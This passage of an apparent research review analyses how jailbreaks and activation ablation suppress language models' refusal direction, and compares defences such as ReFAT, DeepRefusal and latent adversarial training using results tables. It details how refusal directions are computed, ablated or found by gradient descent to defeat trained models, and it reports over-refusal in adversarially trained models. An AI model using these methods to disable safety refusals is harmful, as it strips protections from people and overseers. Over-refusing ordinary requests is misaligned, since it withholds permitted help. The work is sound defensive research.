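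The example works because the reset uses the average instead of the prompt's own earlier value of 0.5. Restoring each prompt's own value would avoid this problem, but resetting the signal would still block some jailbreaks that act on an earlier step. For example, a jailbreak that hides the harm in a request also lowers the refusal signal, because the model detects less harm.

How much this matters depends on whether the reset would make a model refuse any request, even a harmless one. The reset is nearly the same operation as Marshall and colleagues' affine editing with $\alpha = 1$, which brought refusal rates on harmless and harmful requests much closer together in Llama 3 8B. That suggests the reset can cause refusals by itself. Yu and colleagues' checks of general ability suggest the opposite. Llama 3 8B's score on a benchmark of open-ended conversations fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, and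 it would have fallen much further if the model had begun refusing ordinary requests. But it isn't clear which intervention these scores reflect, because the paper's text attributes them to the reset while its table labels the altered models with the abbreviation for ablation. Counting refusals of harmless requests under the reset would settle whether it causes refusals by itself.

A cleaner test would remove the refusal component from the attack and leave the model's own refusal signal alone. This is easy with steering vectors, whereas nobody can edit text that precisely. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model toward "self-awareness", which has no obvious connection to harm, raised attack success from 4% to 42%. A related paper, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), describes earlier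 work in which a steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted how much it reduced safety. But removing the refusal direction from the vector did not fully restore safety, so the rest of the vector must have weakened refusal in some other way.

### Jailbreaks that may not fit

Some text jailbreaks may also work in other ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harmfulness and refusal signals for three kinds of successful jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal and left the harmfulness signal active, which is consistent with Yu and colleagues' account. Requests disguised as code suppressed both signals. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the model complied anyway.

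The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that PAIR shifts activations against the refusal direction. The two teams used different versions of Llama and different harmless prompts, and the layer may matter as well. Chua and colleagues report their main results for layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular. Around layer 12 the two directions are closely aligned, so an attack that lowers the harmfulness signal there would also lower the refusal signal. If the PAIR result holds up, a model can comply while its late layers carry a strong refusal signal, and PAIR can't work by suppressing that signal.

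Chua and colleagues also measured the signals during the model's reply. For the persona prompts and PAIR, both signals were strong again while the model was writing harmful text, but the model did not stop. They suggest that the signals return too late, after the prompt has committed the model to complying. Zhong and Li's persona direction, which suppressed refusals despite being nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, is another possible exception.

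### Answering with a single letter

Refusal can also weaken without an attacker. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) studied a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, where the usual instructions tell the model to reply with only a letter. Llama 3.1 8B often refused the questions when they were open-ended, with the options removed. In the multiple-choice form, it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused in the open-ended form, and it answered those correctly about as often as the rest.

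The instruction to give only a letter, rather than the options, made Llama less likely to refuse. For questions that Llama usually refused, adding this instruction cut the probability of a refusal's first word from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model the question was multiple-choice, without restricting its answer, had much less effect.

The layer 11 measurements fit the suppression account, but they have other possible explanations. Cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions, about a third of that for the same questions in multiple-choice form, and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. As in Yu and colleagues' test, the lower cosine may only reflect that the model is about to write a letter instead of a refusal. The cosine also depends on the whole activation, so the content added by the options and instructions can lower it even if the refusal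 component stays the same.

Epifantsev and colleagues propose that choosing an answer letter competes with refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's first word rose from less than 0.01 to 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect.

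This is evidence that the two outputs compete, but not necessarily that the refusal mechanism is suppressed. Probabilities add up to 1, so anything that makes the letters less likely makes other words more likely, including "I". The heads also can't have caused the low cosine similarity at layer 11, because they are in roughly layers 24 to 31 and a layer can't affect earlier ones in the same forward pass. Even with the heads disabled, refusal remained far below its level without the instruction.

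The evidence from a second model, Qwen3 8B, is weaker. The instruction had the same effect on its answers, but the cosines were close to zero in both formats, and disabling heads did not restore refusal.

Other format constraints may have similar effects. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering models toward output in JSON, a structured data format, also made them refuse less, though the effect was smaller than that of steering them toward compliance. The multiple-choice and JSON demands concern only the form of the reply, and a typical refusal doesn't fit either form. A restoration test on the multiple-choice questions could help separate the explanations. The test would reset the refusal component to the value it has when the same question is open-ended. If refusals returned, the low signal would be part of the cause. If the model still answered with a letter, the format would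 be overriding refusal at a later stage.

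## Refusal-feature adversarial training

If jailbreaks work by lowering the refusal signal, a developer can lower it during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu and colleagues based a defense on this idea, called refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT). Ordinary adversarial training has to search for each perturbation, while ReFAT computes it as the difference between two averages, which takes only a few extra forward passes (runs of the model that don't compute gradients).

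### The training procedure

The training data pair 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers. The model also learns to answer 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous, taken from XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Training changes only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the model's existing ones. The model trains on the data only once because further passes tended to make attacks succeed more often.

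Every four steps, the training program samples 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and computes a new difference-in-means vector for each layer, at the last token of the user's turn. It recomputes the vectors because training keeps changing the activations. When the model processes harmful requests, the program removes these vectors with probability 0.5. In Llama 3 8B, it removes them from layers 8 to 32. The model is trained to refuse whether or not the vectors are removed. The program doesn't remove them for harmless requests, and they aren't removed from the finished model.

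In symbols, with the logarithms written out, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}(\theta) = &-p\;\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,\ \mathbf{H}(x)-\mathbf{R})\big] \\ &-(1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,\ \mathbf{H}(x))\big] \\ &-\mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,\ \mathbf{H}(x))\big]\end{aligned}$$

Here $D_r$ contains harmful requests $x$ paired with refusals $y$, and $D_u$ contains harmless requests paired with answers. $\mathbf{H}(x)$ is the model's activations, $\mathbf{R}$ is the set of refusal vectors for all layers, and $p$ is the probability of removing those vectors from the activations. The value of each line falls as the model assigns more probability to the right reply. The first line trains the model to refuse harmful requests with the vectors removed, the second to refuse them with the vectors intact, and the third to answer harmless requests.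 Setting $p$ to 0 gives plain refusal training, which Yu and colleagues used as a baseline.

This loss doesn't match the paper's definition of ablation, which resets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues explain that they left this average out in training because computing it slowed the work and helped little. Leaving it out would give plain ablation, which removes only the activation's component along the refusal direction. But the printed loss and the pseudocode both subtract the whole refusal vector, whatever the size of that component.

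In the earlier two-dimensional example, the vector has length 5, and the average component along it is 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Subtracting the vector lowers each request's component by 5, so a request at 6.4 moves to 1.4, one at 5 moves to 0, and one at 9 moves to 4. Ablation would move all three to the same value. With subtraction, harmful requests reach the harmless level on average, but a request with an unusually strong signal keeps some of it.

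The difference between projecting out a direction and subtracting it grows when the program repeats the operation in many layers. The residual stream carries the first change forward, so subtracting twice moves the activation twice as far, while projecting out the same direction a second time has no further effect. If the code applies the printed formula at each layer, it may push activations well past the harmless average.

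### Is ablation the worst case?

Yu and colleagues justify relying on one direction by claiming that ablating it approximates the worst-case perturbation that adversarial search is meant to find. As evidence, they cite the comparison with 99 random vectors, in which refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

Doing more damage than 99 random vectors is an easy test to pass. For a small perturbation, the damage is roughly proportional to the vector's cosine similarity with the most damaging direction. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the best of 99 random vectors would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04. The refusal direction could therefore do more damage than all of them with only about 5% of the worst-case effect. A better test would use gradient descent to find the most damaging vector of the same length and compare its effect with that of the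 refusal direction.

As printed, the formulas add the refusal direction, which should strengthen refusal, and score the result by dividing the log-probability of a refusal by that of a compliant reply. Both logarithms are negative, so this ratio falls as refusal becomes more likely. Taken literally, the test would rank a direction as damaging because it makes the model refuse more. These are probably notation errors, but the description of the test needs correcting because the claim depends on it.

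Adversarial training can still work with a perturbation that is merely strong, so a failure of the worst-case claim wouldn't sink the method.

### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, another standard collection. They averaged the verdicts of three judge models. The table gives their results for Llama. R2D2 is adversarial training built on GCG, Xhonneux and colleagues' continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, and LAT perturbs activations. MT-Bench scores open-ended conversations out of 10, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The last column counts forward and backward passes per weight update; a backward pass computes gradients.

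| Llama 3 8B | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | MT-Bench | MMLU | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 53.3% | 7.24 | 65.9 | – |
| Plain refusal training | 4.9% | 28.3% | 29.1% | 50.8% | 6.85 | 65.0 | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | 4.8% | 22.5% | 19.4% | 43.9% | 6.66 | 64.4 | 2,566 / 6 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 7.4% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 36.5% | 6.94 | 65.0 | 11 / 11 |
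| LAT | 3.3% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 6.54 | 63.8 | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | 7.6% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 6.98 | 65.2 | 1.5 / 1 |

ReFAT did best by far against the attack it trained on. Ablation succeeded 10.4% of the time, not much above the 7.6% with no attack at all. The protection also carried over to text, though less completely. GCG's success rate halved, and LAT and continuous adversarial training both did better against it, which is awkward for the claim that ablation stands in for the worst case. (The LAT model was one that its developers had released, so it did not share ReFAT's training data.)

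The other two models show the same pattern. Ablation's success rate fell from 85.6% to 21.1% in Mistral and from 92.8% to 18.8% in Gemma. GCG's fell from 63.5% to 16.6% in Mistral and from 61.4% to 11.6% in Gemma. Some of the other gains had little to do with the refusal direction. Hand-written templates succeeded against the original Gemma 26.2% of the time, and either ReFAT or plain refusal training reduced this to 9.9%.

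ReFAT needs about a ninth as much computation as either LAT or continuous adversarial training, counting both forward and backward passes. The extra half pass comes from sampling 64 requests every four steps, which adds an average of 16 per step, or half of Llama's batch of 32.

Over-refusal barely changed on XSTest, where Llama answered 97.2% of 100 held-out requests before training and 97.6% after. This is a fairly easy test because the training data included other XSTest requests. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ReFAT themselves and measured over-refusal on a different benchmark, where Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10.0% to 29.2% and Mistral's from 22.5% to 45.7%.

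Other teams have also struggled to reproduce the published robustness. In Yi and colleagues' version, ReFAT stopped GCG completely on Llama, but a random-search attack still succeeded 88.1% of the time, compared with 91.8% on the original model. On Qwen2 7B, ReFAT did worse than plain refusal training against every attack. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, excluded ReFAT from their comparison because it has no official implementation and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, found that it scored below the undefended model on five of eight models. All of these teams were promoting rival defenses and had less reason to tune ReFAT carefully, but the original figures now look like the favorable end of a wide range.

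### Italian and slang

Some GCG suffixes still worked on the ReFAT-trained Llama. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the suffix led the model to reply in Italian, apologizing for any offense before writing code it should have refused to write. In another, the suffix led it to answer in slangy English. Yu and colleagues observed that successful suffixes often moved the model into a style far from that of the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction. They recommend computing the direction from more varied requests.

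The diagnosis is plausible. A direction estimated from standard English instructions captures what separates harmful from harmless requests in standard English. ReFAT then trains the model, also on standard English, to refuse without that signal. Whatever the model learns to rely on instead may not work when the conversation changes language or register.

Another possible explanation is that the model separates harmful from harmless requests less well outside English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested 14 languages and found that the refusal direction transfers well between them, but that in many languages other than English, harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated, even where the direction closely matches the English one. If that is the cause, a more varied sample wouldn't help much, because it would produce much the same direction.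 But in the printed failures the harmful request was in English and only the suffix pushed the model into another language, so the model should have been able to detect the harm. The switch in the language of the reply may matter more, but there are too few examples to tell.

### Removal at random layers and tokens

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, changed both the direction and the places where training removes it. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes a single direction before training, using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure, and keeps it fixed. During training, the activation $\mathbf{h}$ of token $t$ at layer $l$ becomes

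$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\;\hat{\mathbf{r}}\,(\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{h})$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The program draws $Q_l$ once for each layer and $M_{l,t}$ once for each token within it. With $p = 0.5$, a given token at a given layer loses its refusal component a quarter of the time. The tokens include those of the reply, so the model is trained to refuse even when the component is missing partway through an answer. Some training replies also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then switch to a refusal.

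On Llama 3 8B, refusal-feature adversarial training cut the success rate of ablation attacks from 92.5% to 0.2% and of prefill attacks from 86.8% to 0.4%. Against Mistral 7B, however, requests disguised as code still succeeded 73.5% of the time. The training also lowered Llama's conversation score from 6.89 to 5.94, compared with 6.27 after plain refusal training, although its knowledge score hardly changed.

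Xie and colleagues chose a fixed direction because recomputed ones were unstable and often failed to control refusal. When they recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, ablation still succeeded about 70% to 76% of the time. Prefill attacks also succeeded 76.2% of the time against that variant, which suggests something else about its training had changed. But leaving out the harmful openings can't explain the ablation result, because ablation succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against the fixed-direction version trained without them.

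ReFAT doesn't test whether the vectors it removes still affect refusal. It computes each vector by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, which always produces a vector because the two sets of requests differ. Arditi and colleagues tested each candidate vector before using it. Without such a test, once training has begun to change how the model refuses, ReFAT could spend many steps removing a vector that no longer affects refusal.

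DeepRefusal is also relevant to the language failures. Xie and colleagues tested their models on the same 440 harmful requests in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, taken from an existing multilingual benchmark. Llama 3 8B complied with 20% to 29% of them before training and under 1% afterward, although the training added no data in those languages. So training with a refusal direction derived from English can also work in other languages. However, the comparison doesn't include a model with plain refusal training, which might have produced much of the same improvement.

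### Removing part of the direction

The January 2025 variant by Yi and colleagues keeps ReFAT's changing direction but removes only some of its coordinates, on the grounds that not every coordinate matters equally for safety. They pair 128 harmful with 128 harmless requests and record the difference between the activations in each pair. They then keep the 30% of coordinates whose differences vary least from pair to pair:

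$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \lambda\,(\mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{d})$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}$ is the average difference, the mask $\mathbf{m}$ has a 1 for each coordinate kept and a 0 for the rest, and $\odot$ multiplies $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{m}$ coordinate by coordinate. The factor $\lambda$ weakens the subtraction and is set to 0.6 because larger values made the model's text less fluent.

Low variance is a questionable sign of importance, because this filter would keep coordinates that hardly respond to anything along with those that respond steadily to harm. Yi and colleagues also found that robustness kept improving until the mask retained about 80% of the coordinates, so most of the direction seems to be useful.

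Their best result was on HarmBench, where the random-search attack succeeded against their defended Llama only 13.8% of the time, compared with 88.1% against ReFAT. But the defense also includes a step at inference time that looks for harmless requests that sound harmful and shifts their activations toward those of ordinary requests, to reduce over-refusal. Without this step, the attack succeeded 67.9% of the time, and anyone who holds the weights can leave it out. On AdvBench, the same attack succeeded 63.0% of the time even with the step, close to its 65.0% against ReFAT. These results make it hard to credit the mask with much of the improvement.

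### A second mechanism or a moved one

If a model still refuses when an attacker ablates the refusal direction it had before adversarial training, it may now depend just as heavily on a new direction. An attacker who repeats the difference-in-means procedure would then succeed. Alternatively, the model may have a second way to refuse, so that removing only one isn't enough. Training may have created the second way or strengthened a minor cause that was already there, like $b$ in the invented model.

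Comparing the old direction with a recomputed one helps separate these cases. Xie and colleagues did this for Llama 3 8B at several removal probabilities. The table shows how often ablating each direction succeeded and how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Removal probability $p$ | Old direction | Recomputed direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
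| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At a probability of 0.3, refusal has moved to a new direction. Attacking the old direction hardly works any more, but attacking the new one works about as well as attacking the old one did before adversarial training. A developer who tested only the old direction would have thought the defense succeeded. From 0.5 upward both attacks fail, so the move to a new direction can't fully explain the results. The model also over-refuses, rejecting nearly half of the borderline harmless requests at a probability of 1. Training may therefore have partly lowered its threshold for refusing instead of giving it a new way to recognize harm.

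The outcome varies between models. With the same training at 0.5, the old direction failed completely on Llama 2 7B, while a recomputed one succeeded 36.9% of the time. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift after latent adversarial training of the same model. The model became more resistant to refusal vectors taken from other models but more vulnerable to its own.

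A failed attack with a recomputed direction isn't conclusive either, since the attacker may have estimated the direction poorly. Coalson and Hong retested DeepRefusal and got 16.0% on Llama 3 and 1.0% on Llama 2, the reverse of Xie and colleagues' ranking. When they found the direction by gradient descent, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, the figure for Llama 3 rose to 37.5%. So the trained model still depended partly on a single direction, which gradient descent found better than subtracting averages did.

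Coalson and Hong also trained models specifically to stop refusal from moving to another direction. They found a refusal direction, trained the model to refuse without it, found the next direction, and repeated this for ten rounds. In one version, each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could go back to using earlier ones, as it can under ReFAT. With all ten directions ablated together in Llama 3 8B, this version complied with 97% of harmful requests. In the other version, each round removed every direction found so far, and ablating all ten raised compliance only to 1%.

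That contrast is partly expected, because the second version was trained to refuse under nearly the same conditions as the test. A newly computed direction is a more independent test. One computed by subtracting averages never succeeded, and one found by gradient descent succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 93.0% for the original model. Removing everything found so far seems to produce refusal that no single direction controls well.

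The evidence for ReFAT itself is thinner. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether the direction used in the ablation attack came from the original model or the trained one, so the drop to 10.4% could mean either that the direction moved or that a second mechanism also produces refusals. The replies they print are slight evidence for a second mechanism. Under ablation, the original Llama opened with a friendly remark and then gave the harmful answer, while the trained one opened in the same chatty tone and then refused. Ablation apparently still changed how the reply began, but something else in the model produced the refusal.

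Nobody has identified what that something is, and it may not be a direction. In Coalson and Hong's Llama model, the first five directions were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but the last five were nearly inactive on both. The model still refused with all ten removed, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds made refusal depend on nonlinear computations that a search for directions can't detect.

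## Latent adversarial training

ReFAT and DeepRefusal both start from a refusal direction that researchers already know how to compute, but latent adversarial training (LAT) does not need one. At each step, the training program searches for a limited change to the model's activations that makes the model misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite that change. The change might weaken the refusal direction or something nobody has described. The developer only has to choose where the search can change activations and by how much, but both choices matter a good deal.

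### A search with a limit

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took a method from image classification and applied it to language models in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They split the model at a chosen layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a text $x_i$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an output. The objective is

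$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\,\le\,\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training toward a desired output $y_i$, but applies the perturbation $\delta_i$ to the model's intermediate activations instead of its input. The search for $\delta_i$ follows the gradient of the loss for a few steps and shortens $\delta_i$ whenever its length exceeds the bound $\epsilon$.

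In the invented model that refuses when $2a + b - 1.5$ is above 0, a harmful prompt has $a = b = 1$ and a score of 1.5. The score falls fastest if $a$ drops twice as much as $b$, so such a search moves the activation a distance of 0.67 to (0.4, 0.7), where the score reaches 0. Lowering $a$ alone would take a move of 0.75, and removing it completely, as ablation does, is a move of length 1. The search finds a shorter route than the partial explanation "$a$ causes refusal" would suggest, and it lowers $b$ without anyone knowing that $b$ matters.

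Whether this training helps depends on the bound. Below 0.67, the search can't make the model comply, so training has little to correct. At 1.41 or more, the search can move a harmful prompt to (0, 0), where the model can't refuse without also refusing typical harmless prompts. Nobody can read these distances directly from a real model, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) sets the bound at 6.0 for a version of LAT that serves as a baseline, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which uses LAT against information leaks, sets it at 2.0. These values aren't comparable, because activations differ in length between models and between layers.

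The choice of which layer to perturb also matters, because earlier layers have already run and only later ones can detect the perturbation and compensate for it. Perturbing a very late layer leaves few layers to do this, while perturbing a very early one makes the method close to adversarial training on embeddings. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and settled on the fourth of 32 in Llama 2 7B.

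Perturbing an activation partway through the model can also give it values that no real input would produce. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it lets the search reach failures that nobody has found a prompt for. But some of the training may then go into resisting changes that no prompt could cause. To limit this, they keep every number in a perturbed activation within the range that occurs naturally in the same batch.

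Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's activations during training as a substitute for unknown inputs. It was not intended to stop attackers from changing activations directly, and the threat model explicitly excludes attackers with that access. Whether it also protects an open model against ablation is a separate question.

### Away from refusal or toward harm

The search in the formula above is untargeted, meaning it only makes the desired output less likely. When the desired output is a refusal, the search can do this by making the model produce gibberish. The model then learns, at least in part, to resist perturbations that make it incoherent.

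Casper and colleagues tested LAT on Llama 2, but not against jailbreaks. They first trained the model on a mixture of good and bad text, along with eight planted triggers that each produced a nonsense reply. They then tried to remove the bad behavior by training on good text only. LAT matched or beat embedding-space training at making the model forget the bad text. For the planted triggers, LAT did better on one dataset and worse on the other, and some configurations of both methods strengthened the triggers.

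Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave the search a target in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. If $P_\delta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a reply under the perturbation $\delta$, the search solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\,\le\,\epsilon}\;-\log P_\delta(\tilde{y})\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

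and the model then trains on the same expression with the two replies exchanged:

$$\min_{\theta}\;-\log P_\delta(y)\;-\;\log\big(1-P_\delta(\tilde{y})\big)\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

Sheshadri and colleagues compute the last term without any perturbation, and it keeps the model useful on harmless requests. A targeted perturbation can't succeed by causing gibberish, because it has to make one particular harmful answer likely. On Llama 3 8B, they found that training with untargeted perturbations defended about as well as targeted training or slightly worse against most attacks, and much worse against GCG and prefill attacks.

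Using a target reintroduces an assumption, though a weaker one than ReFAT's. The developer no longer has to know how the model refuses, but has to supply examples of harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues generated theirs with another model, Zephyr 7B.

They also perturbed four layers instead of one, with a separate bound for each, and only at the prompt's tokens. Arditi and colleagues' ablation also acts on the reply's tokens, so a model that resisted every perturbation in the search might not resist the ablation.

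### Six attacks on Llama

Sheshadri and colleagues added other methods to refusal training, which raises the probability of refusals and lowers that of harmful answers. On Llama 2 7B, they compared R2D2, embedding-space training, and embedding-space training combined with LAT. On Llama 3 8B, they tested only plain refusal training and the full combination. The table gives the Llama 3 results. AutoPrompt is an earlier attack related to GCG, and the many-shot attack puts a long series of example exchanges before the request.

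| Llama 3 8B | Original | Refusal training | With embedding training and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefill | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Answers harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

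The full combination did at least as well as refusal training alone against every attack. But refusal training produced most of the improvement against every attack except PAIR. The rest of the improvement could have come from either the embedding perturbations or LAT, since Sheshadri and colleagues did not test the two separately on this model.

On Llama 2, combining latent adversarial training (LAT) with embedding-space training gave the lowest average success rate across the six attacks. LAT could only improve this slightly, however, because the average was already 1.7% after embedding-space training alone. Adding LAT raised the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 94.4% to 96.2%, but lowered the conversation score from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1.

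The clearest gain is in computational efficiency. Measured in forward and backward passes, the combination needed nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much. The gap in GPU hours was smaller, but R2D2 still took about 36 times as many as the combination, which matched or outperformed it on all but one measure.

The success rates are less certain than the ranking. Sheshadri and colleagues read some of the replies and estimated that, in some cases, most of the jailbreaks their judge counted were not real. A different judge gave much higher rates, such as 54.0% instead of 8.9% for PAIR against the original Llama 3. The methods compared similarly under both judges. Sheshadri and colleagues also found, by hand, ways of wording requests that still worked on the finished model.

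None of the six attacks intervened on activations or changed weights. In the closest test, which concerned a different problem, Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to help remove hazardous knowledge from models, then retrained the models repeatedly on two examples of that knowledge. The retraining recovered an average of 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT also helped remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave harmfully.

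As with embedding-space attacks, LAT's success on such different problems reveals little about how refusal works. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that LAT removes the parts of a model responsible for unwanted behavior, but they write that their results support this and do not confirm it.

### Perturbing the input instead

The embedding-space training in these experiments is Xhonneux and colleagues' method. Its search is also targeted, but every perturbation passes through the whole model. They set the perturbation radius relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, which makes the bound easier to interpret than one set deeper in the network. They found that R2D2 required at least 299 times as much computation as their entire training run.

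The resulting robustness largely carried over to text attacks. In a small set of Gemma models, the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG had a correlation of 0.99. Training on the same data without perturbations did not improve robustness, so the gain came from the perturbations. However, PAIR still often succeeded against two of the models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. With a second version of the method, none of the attacks tested on Phi-3-mini succeeded, but the test used only 40 requests, and zero successes out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

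Xhonneux and colleagues also showed that over-refusal in adversarially trained models can easily go unnoticed. The R2D2 model refused the request "Tell me a story" but agreed when they asked politely, and it responded to harmful requests in the same way. It had apparently learned to refuse the blunt commands typical of its training data, whatever they asked for. Standard knowledge tests missed this because researchers usually run them without the chat template, and the model refused much less without it.

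### What LAT did to the refusal direction

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues studied how LAT changes the refusal direction. They expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions, making it harder to ablate. They compared the original Llama 2 7B with two versions they trained using Casper and colleagues' code, one with perturbed embeddings and one with perturbations at layer 4. Both versions were trained with an untargeted search for perturbations, so the results don't directly apply to Sheshadri and colleagues' method.

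Abbas and Petrova took the difference between the activations for the harmful and harmless requests in each of 100 pairs. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions, or components, that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors.

| Llama 2 7B | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
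| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% | about 74% |

LAT concentrated the differences, although the researchers had expected it to spread them out. They infer that a single vector now approximates refusal better. The table supports this only weakly, because the first component grew by about 5 percentage points and the second by about 15. The first component went from ten times the size of the second to less than three times, so "more two-dimensional" would describe the change at least as well as "closer to a single direction". The components also reflect everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests, including their topics, not just what the model uses to refuse.

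In a more direct test, Abbas and Petrova computed a difference-in-means direction for each model at layer 14 and ablated it while the model processed 520 harmful requests. The LAT model then refused 16.9% of the requests, the original model 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. On these figures, LAT made the model slightly easier to attack.

But the 95% confidence intervals for the first two figures, 13.7% to 20.1% and 16.9% to 23.9%, overlap. The difference is 18 requests out of 520, or about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. The intervals also account only for the choice of requests, not for variation between training runs. The comparison tests one attack on one model, so the claim that LAT weakens resistance to ablation is unproven.

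The results also look quite different when each model faces directions taken from the others. The table shows how often the models still refused.

| Source of the ablated direction | Original model | Embedding-trained model | LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| Embedding-trained model | – | 38.1% | – |
| LAT model | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

The LAT model refused most often under both of the directions that were tested on all three models. Its own direction was the most damaging one for every model. Under that direction, the embedding-trained model refused only 13.7% of the time, so the 38.1% refusal rate that had made it seem by far the most robust mostly reflects a poor direction rather than a robust refusal mechanism. If the attacker can use the most damaging of the available directions, the LAT model has the best result of the three, although its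 interval overlaps with that of the embedding-trained model.

A self-attack mixes together how well a model refuses without a given direction and how good a direction its activations provide. The experiment separates the two, and LAT seems to have improved both.

### A clearer explanation as a better target

The direction from the LAT model nearly halved the original model's remaining refusals, from 20.4% to 10.8%, although the original had never had this training. The original model must therefore already have depended on something close to that direction, which averaging its own activations had only approximated. LAT apparently made an existing signal easier to measure, which helps both researchers trying to explain refusal and attackers trying to disable it.

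Training of this kind could plausibly strengthen a signal instead of spreading it out. In the earlier example, the average component along the refusal direction was 6.4 for harmful requests and 1.4 for harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses above 4 and a perturbation can lower the component by at most 3. An average harmful request can then drop to 3.4, and the model complies. Training could fix this by adding a second cause of refusal, but it could also just raise the harmful average to 10, leaving 7 after the perturbation. The gap between harmful and harmless requests would then grow, and the direction would account for more of the difference between them.

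That solution protects against any perturbation within the bound but not against ablation, which sets the component to zero however large it was. ReFAT prevents this solution because the vector it removes grows with the signal. Nobody has checked whether the LAT-trained Llama 2 learned this solution, but it would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that ablation succeeded almost as often against a LAT-trained Llama 3 as against the original.

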